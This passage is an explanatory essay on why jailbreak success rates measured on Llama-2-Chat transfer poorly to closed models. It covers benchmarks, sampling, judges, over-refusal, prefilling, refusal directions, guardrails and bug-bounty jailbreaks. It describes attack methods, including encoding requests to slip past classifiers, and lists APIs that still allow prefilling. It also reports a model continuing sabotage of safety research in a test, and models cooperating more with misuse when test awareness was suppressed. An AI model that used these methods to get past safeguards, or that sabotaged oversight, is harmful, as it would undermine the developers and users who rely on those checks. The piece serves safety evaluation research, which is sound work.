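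The requests are also often undemanding. One of the HarmBench developers spent ten minutes searching Google for the answers to 20 random AdvBench requests, and half were easy to find. None of the answers were easy to find for 20 of the requests with background text, which ask for something specific to that text.

Llama-2-Chat stood out much less on these more specific requests. GCG succeeded on 58.0 percent of them with Llama-2-Chat 7B and 77.8 percent with Qwen 7B, a gap of about 20 points, compared with 45 points on the standard requests. For Llama-2-Chat 70B, GCG's success rate rose from 36.0 percent on standard requests to 68.0 percent on the more specific ones. Researchers who relied on AdvBench or similar lists probably overestimated how much harder Llama-2-Chat was to attack than other models.

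### Repeated attempts

A model's attack success rate also depends on how many answers the researcher collects for each request. *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a blog post by the AI testing-tool company Promptfoo, describes an experiment in which unaltered harmful requests succeeded 83 percent of the time on Llama-2-Chat 7B. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each request at a very high temperature and kept the best one. *HarmBench* took only the most probable answer, and the same model complied with none of the unaltered standard requests.

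If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^K$. With 50 attempts and a rate of 83 percent,

$$p=1-(1-0.83)^{1/50}\approx 0.035$$

The 83 percent corresponds to about 3.5 percent per attempt. This is a simplification, since some requests are much more likely to succeed than others, and the two studies used different requests and judges. It still shows why an attack that makes dozens of attempts should be compared with simply repeating the original request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* therefore also tests unchanged requests, sampling several answers to each, alongside the attacks.

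Fang and colleagues' conference slides express the success rate as a function of the dataset, the model, the judge and the protocol. Two published rates therefore measure a difference between models only if the dataset, judge and protocol are the same.

### Refusing too much

A model that refused every request would score perfectly on an attack test, because these tests contain only harmful requests. Llama-2-Chat's low attack success rates could therefore partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. Meta found that it often refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, as did Zong and colleagues.

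Llama-2-Chat's general caution probably explains some of its record on plain requests, but much less of its resistance to GCG. Meade and colleagues trained an imitation of Llama-2-Chat 7B that refused almost as readily, yet GCG still jailbroke it within a few steps.

HarmBench tested Llama-2-Chat with the default system prompt, which Meta had stopped recommending six months earlier. This further complicates the comparison, because many people were by then using the model without that prompt, which may have made it both more helpful and easier to attack.

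The same problem affects newer tests of defences. Niloy and Rahaman added a system prompt that reminded two models to refuse harmful requests however someone presented them. On only 20 prompts, scored by the simple judge, the attack success rate fell from 50 to 10 percent on Mistral 7B and from 45 to 5 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. Niloy and Rahaman did not measure how many harmless requests the models refused with the reminder, so it may also have made the models considerably less useful to ordinary users.

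### Answers that are no use

A judge can also count an attack as successful even when the answer is useless. *HarmBench* does this deliberately, to measure whether a model complies separately from whether it is able to do the task. For a request to write a malicious program, a clear attempt counts even if the code does not work. This is a sensible way to compare safety training, but it means equal success rates on Llama-2-Chat 7B and a much more capable model do not imply equal danger.

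An answer to a copyright request counts only if it contains the protected text, and under this stricter rule a weak model can look safe. With no attack, the rate rose from 4 percent on Qwen 7B to 10 percent on the 14B model and 26 percent on the 72B model. The developers explain that small models cannot reproduce the text. Probably for the same reason, Koala 7B had a rate of zero under every attack, although it was one of the easier models to attack on standard requests.

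Attacks on weak models can also appear to succeed when they haven't. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* left one attack on Qwen 14B out of its results after a manual check, because the model had often just repeated the harmful question. It also left out GCG and another attack on MPT 7B because the automatic judges had overestimated their success.

A model that cannot decode an encoded request often gives a confused answer, which Niloy and Rahaman's simple rule tended to count as a successful attack. Their language-model judge, which had a separate label for confusion, rated only 7.1 percent of the answers to encoded requests fully harmful. A more capable model could decode more of these requests, and would then have to recognise and refuse them. An old 7B model's failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that its safety training would protect a stronger model.

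## What carries over to closed systems

People often cite experiments on Llama-2-Chat as evidence about closed systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. They may mean that an attack developed on the open model also works on a closed one, that the closed model's weights have the same weakness, or that the product people use is vulnerable to the attack. Each claim needs different evidence, and outsiders can gather only part of it.

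| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who can gather it |
|---|---|---|
| An attack made on an open model works on a closed one | The same attack string, sent to the closed model | Anyone with access to the closed model |
| A closed model would show the same weakness if its weights were available | The same experiment, run afresh on the closed weights | The developer, and testers with special access |
| A deployed product is open to the attack | Tests of the whole product with its safeguards running | Outsiders in part, and the developer in full |

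In 2023, suffixes made on Vicuna and Guanaco rarely transferred to Claude 2, working on about 2 percent of requests, but someone with Claude 2's weights might still have found others that worked. A developer may also know that its model tends to continue a reply that opens harmfully, and prevent customers from supplying that opening.

### Why attacks on text transfer and attacks on activations do not

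Text jailbreaks can transfer between language models, and altered images that fool one image classifier often fool others. But two studies in 2024 found that image jailbreaks did not transfer between vision-language models, which read both images and text. To explain the difference, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal representation usually cannot.

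They proved this for a simple case. Suppose a model turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second model represents the same information differently, with

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w$$

where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel out, so both models give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects them equally. But adding a vector $\delta$ to the internal representation changes the first model's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. If $w=(1,0)$, $\delta=(1,0)$ and $Q$ swaps the two numbers, the first output changes by 1 and the second doesn't change at all.

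Real models have far more than two dimensions, which makes accidental agreement less likely. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the average magnitude of the best first-model attack's effect on the second model is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times its effect on the first. For Llama 2 7B, which uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, this is about 1.2 percent, and the effect is in the wrong direction half the time.

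The experiments mostly followed this pattern. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Pixel changes found using some of the classifiers worked about as well, or slightly worse, on the others, while changes to the inner layers seldom transferred.

For language models, researchers tested soft prompts, which are vectors placed before the request that need not match any real tokens. They optimised 80 such vectors on one model and inserted them into others with the same vector length. The vectors rarely made the other models more harmful. This evidence against transfer is weaker than it looks, because the attack's success varied widely between runs even on the model it was made for.

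Text suffixes made with GCG on pairs of vision-language models had success rates from 0 to 100 percent when each was tried on 14 other models. There was some sign of better transfer between models built on the same language model.

Closely related models were an exception for soft prompts too. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved 13 versions, including the original. Soft prompts made on one version often worked on the others. The average cosine similarity between the activations of any two versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

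A refusal direction computed on Llama-2-Chat 7B is unlikely to represent refusal in GPT or Claude, and customers can't insert it through an API. Researchers can use the same procedure to find a refusal direction in a closed model, but they need the model's weights to run it.

Under the theory, suffixes can transfer between models but won't necessarily do so. The proof assumes two models with identical outputs, and models with different safety training differ most on harmful requests. This may be why suffixes made on other models almost never worked on Llama-2-Chat 7B. The earlier success on GPT-3.5 also fits the theory, since those suffixes were made using Vicuna, which had learned to imitate ChatGPT's answers. A company that builds a closed product by fine-tuning an open model has more reason to worry, because attackers can search for suffixes on the open model.

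### What developers have tested on their own models

The best evidence for the second claim comes from developers who publish white-box experiments on their own closed models. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards, reports several. Researchers read the model's activations for signs that it recognised a test or knew it was doing something wrong. They also steered the activations to reduce its awareness of being tested, which did not change its behaviour dramatically.

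Steering apparently had a larger effect on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to the commentary *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, suppressing the directions for test awareness increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. If this account is right, a direction in a closed model's activations can affect how readily it helps with harm, as in Llama-2-Chat. But the two Claude models responded differently, even though the same company made them.

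The June card lists no white-box analysis of refusal, so it doesn't show whether removing one direction would disable Claude's refusals, as it does in many open models.

A developer can also make a version without refusals by leaving out part of the training. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 describes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Outside evaluators may receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. A helpful-only version lets testers measure what the model can do when it does not refuse, but it is poor evidence of how easily someone could remove refusals from the finished model.

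Outsiders had already found that prefilling Claude Sonnet 4's response with a long harmful opening, which its API then allowed, greatly reduced refusals. In the June tests, Anthropic used Mythos 5 itself and a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.8 to probe Mythos 5 in about 2,900 simulated sessions. Some sessions included earlier turns, written in Mythos 5's voice, in which it had behaved harmfully. Mythos 5 was more likely to continue such behaviour than Claude Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview, and about as likely as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 resisted prefilling slightly less well than Sonnet 4.6.

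The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a related test on Mythos 5 before its release. AISI gave the model records of work in which the model appeared to have begun sabotaging AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for Mythos Preview and 1 percent for Opus 4.8. AISI noted that the models might never encounter such a situation in real use.

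These tests differ from the experiments on Llama-2-Chat 7B, which fixed the first few words of one answer. They show that newer closed models can still follow a bad start, but not whether safety training mainly changes the first tokens, which would require comparing token probabilities with those of the base model. For another part of its work, AISI received token probabilities through access that Anthropic does not offer the public, so a developer can allow some of this research without sharing its weights.

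### Training a model to reason about a policy

Llama-2-Chat learned to refuse from example answers and from reward models' scores. Newer training often includes a written policy. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in 2024, the developer trains a model to recall the relevant rules in its chain of thought and apply them to the request before answering. If $z$ is the reasoning and $y$ the answer, then

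$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Llama-2-Chat has no separate reasoning step. In a reasoning model, an attack can succeed by changing either the reasoning or how the model gets from its reasoning to its answer, so an experiment on the first words of the answer covers only part of the process.

In principle, a model trained to apply rules should handle unfamiliar requests better than one trained on examples of refusals, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were trained to apply rules, and gpt-oss-120b was the most robust of the ten models in *Jailbreak Foundry*. In earlier experiments on gpt-oss-20b and other reasoning models, though, the reasoning seldom changed an outcome that was already likely at the start.

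*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reported that combining known jailbreak techniques raised the success rate on gpt-oss-20b from 14.3 to 71.4 percent. That is an increase from one to five of seven harm categories, so the test is too small to show how often the training fails. It does show that reasoning about safety did not protect the model from every unfamiliar combination.

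Newer models' refusals can also be harder to detect. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes reasoning models that avoid a sensitive question by repeating government propaganda or steering the user towards another account of events. Searching for stock phrases worked fairly well on Llama-2-Chat, whose refusals were uniform, but it would miss these answers. *Refusal Steering* uses a language model to identify refusals instead. Anyone repeating the refusal-direction experiment on a closed reasoning model would probably have to do the same.

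The gpt-oss models are also a better substitute for OpenAI's closed models than Llama-2-Chat is, because they come from the same company and use some of the same safety methods. Their weights are public, so outsiders can study them directly.

### The argument from a shared recipe

Researchers who consider Llama-2-Chat informative argue that if a weakness results from the usual sequence of pretraining, fine-tuning and RLHF, other models trained the same way should have it too. Some predictions of this kind have come true. Fine-tuning removed refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as it had from Llama-2-Chat, and prefilling weakened the refusals of a Claude model.

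The opposing argument is that outsiders cannot see which parts of the training recipe a closed developer has changed. Training on a few hundred recovery examples made Llama-2-Chat 7B much harder to attack by prefilling, but its refusals of plain requests would have looked the same from outside. A closed developer could have added similar examples without saying so. Models from a single company also differ a great deal, as AISI's results for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 illustrate, so an attack's success rate on a Meta model from 2023 can hardly predict its rate on either.

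The first argument is stronger for some weaknesses than for others. Removing refusals by fine-tuning seems to require little more than refusals that depend on the model's weights, which every current chat model has, and an attacker who can train those weights. The dependence on a few opening words follows more from the choice of training examples, which a developer can change. In both cases, a result on Llama-2-Chat is a good reason to run the experiment on a closed model, though it is a poor substitute for that experiment.

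### What a product adds to the model

Even a successful experiment on closed weights would not settle the third claim, because a product surrounds the model with other safeguards. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, divide these guardrails by when they act. Some check the user's message before the model receives it, some monitor the model while it computes, and some check its answer before the user sees it. An attack succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer and the guardrails let the exchange through:

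$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{harmful answer})\times P(\text{guardrails allow it}\mid\text{harmful answer})$$

If a model gives a harmful answer to half of an attacker's requests and the guardrails let through 4 percent of those answers, the attack succeeds 2 percent of the time. Experiments on Llama-2-Chat by itself measure only how often the model gives harmful answers.

The June system card shows how much the second factor can vary. Anthropic tested its models as browser agents against malicious instructions hidden in web pages. This danger differs from a user's harmful request, but Anthropic tested the same attacks with and without safeguards. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning.

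| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards | With updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7 percent | 6.5 percent | 0 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.08 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7 percent | 24.7 percent | 1.16 percent |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were about equally vulnerable without safeguards, but with the first set of safeguards, attacks succeeded 13 times as often on Mythos 5. Anthropic developed the updated set in response. That set's near-perfect scores come from the same 129 test scenarios that exposed the problem, so they are weaker evidence of how well it would stop new attacks.

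The public version of Fable 5 also has classifiers for high-risk subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. When one is triggered, another model, Opus 4.8, takes over. This happened in more than half of the conversations across about 440 test sessions aimed at misuse. In those sessions, Fable 5 appeared less open to misuse than Opus 4.8. An outsider who tests Fable 5 may therefore be reading an answer from Opus 4.8.

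A provider can also give different customers different safeguards. Anthropic relaxes some of them, through Mythos 5.1, for people and organisations it has vetted. In Anthropic's September tests, safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, much as Meta's default prompt had made Llama-2-Chat more cautious. But visitors to claude.ai cannot delete the prompt, as users of Llama-2-Chat could. A provider can also suspend an account that repeatedly sends harmful requests, whereas someone running an open model at home has no provider account to suspend.

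Outsiders now get somewhat better information about which safeguard refused a request. In 2024, *HarmBench* could not determine whether Claude or a filter had refused. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that when a safety classifier declines a request, the API marks the response as a refusal and names the policy area. This helps researchers distinguish the classifier's refusals from the model's, but only for requests the classifier blocks.

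### Which APIs still allow prefilling

An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended writing the start of Claude's answer to keep its format fixed or a role-playing character consistent. Since Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic has generally not let outside customers do this, though its own testers still can. Mythos 5 was more susceptible to prefilled content than several earlier models, which makes this the clearest case of a known model weakness that outside customers generally cannot exploit.

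Anthropic has restricted other controls. Customers of Claude Opus 5.5 cannot turn off the model's reasoning or force it to begin with a tool call, though Anthropic does not present these changes as safety measures in its documentation.

Several other providers still offer prefilling:

- DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* has a test version of the feature, which makes the model begin its answer with the customer's text. In reasoning mode, customers can supply reasoning text too.
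- Huawei Cloud supported it in documentation updated in August 2026.
- Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* describes it for the company's Qwen models.
- Mistral appears as a supporting provider in LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, the documentation of a software library that connects to many APIs. The same list includes Anthropic, which is out of date for newer Claude models.

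For open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, removing the prefill feature would protect only the provider's own service, since anyone can prefill a downloaded copy. For a model available only through an API, removing it blocks the simplest version of the attack. It also prevents outside researchers from repeating the Llama-2-Chat experiment, so they depend more on the developer's own tests.

### Jailbreaks from bug bounties and red-teamers

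Attacks on a product may also differ from the ones researchers use on open models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in May, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Fifteen came from Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, and five from expert red-teaming organisations. Only six came from the established academic literature, including GCG.

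The study measured how much a jailbreak reduces a model's abilities, rather than how often it works. Zhu and colleagues applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, and calculated the relative loss of accuracy

$$D=\frac{a_{\text{normal}}-a_{\text{jailbroken}}}{a_{\text{normal}}}$$

A fall from 80 to 60 percent correct would be a 25 percent loss. The researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might.

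The average loss in performance was 33.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Many of the jailbreaks put the request into a code, and the stronger models were better at decoding it. The loss may be larger on harder tasks. In a preliminary test of agents, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40 percent on average. Zhu and colleagues advised developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe.

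Llama-2-Chat is a poor test of attacks that use codes. Unlike codes, GCG suffixes caused almost no loss of ability in any of the Claude models. If such a suffix got past a model's refusals, the answer would probably be about as good as usual.

The choice of jailbreaks suggests that Anthropic's researchers did not consider the academic attacks representative of the ones their products face. One reason is probably that the products use classifiers. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used codes, which can hide a request from a classifier as well as from the model. Llama-2-Chat has no classifier unless its user adds one, so researchers who test on it have little reason to develop such attacks. However, the study does not compare the success rates of academic and other jailbreaks, and most jailbreaks from either source failed against the current classifiers.

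Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack from 2026, got past the classifier protecting three Claude models on 92 to 100 percent of 25 harmful biology requests, and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5 percent. The 92 to 100 percent range is not an attack success rate, because the classifier would presumably also let through an exchange in which the model refused. Zhu and colleagues put the attack in the same broad class as GCG, because both search for a string to add to the request. Old suffixes made on open models may be of little use against current products, but searching for suffixes automatically is still relevant.
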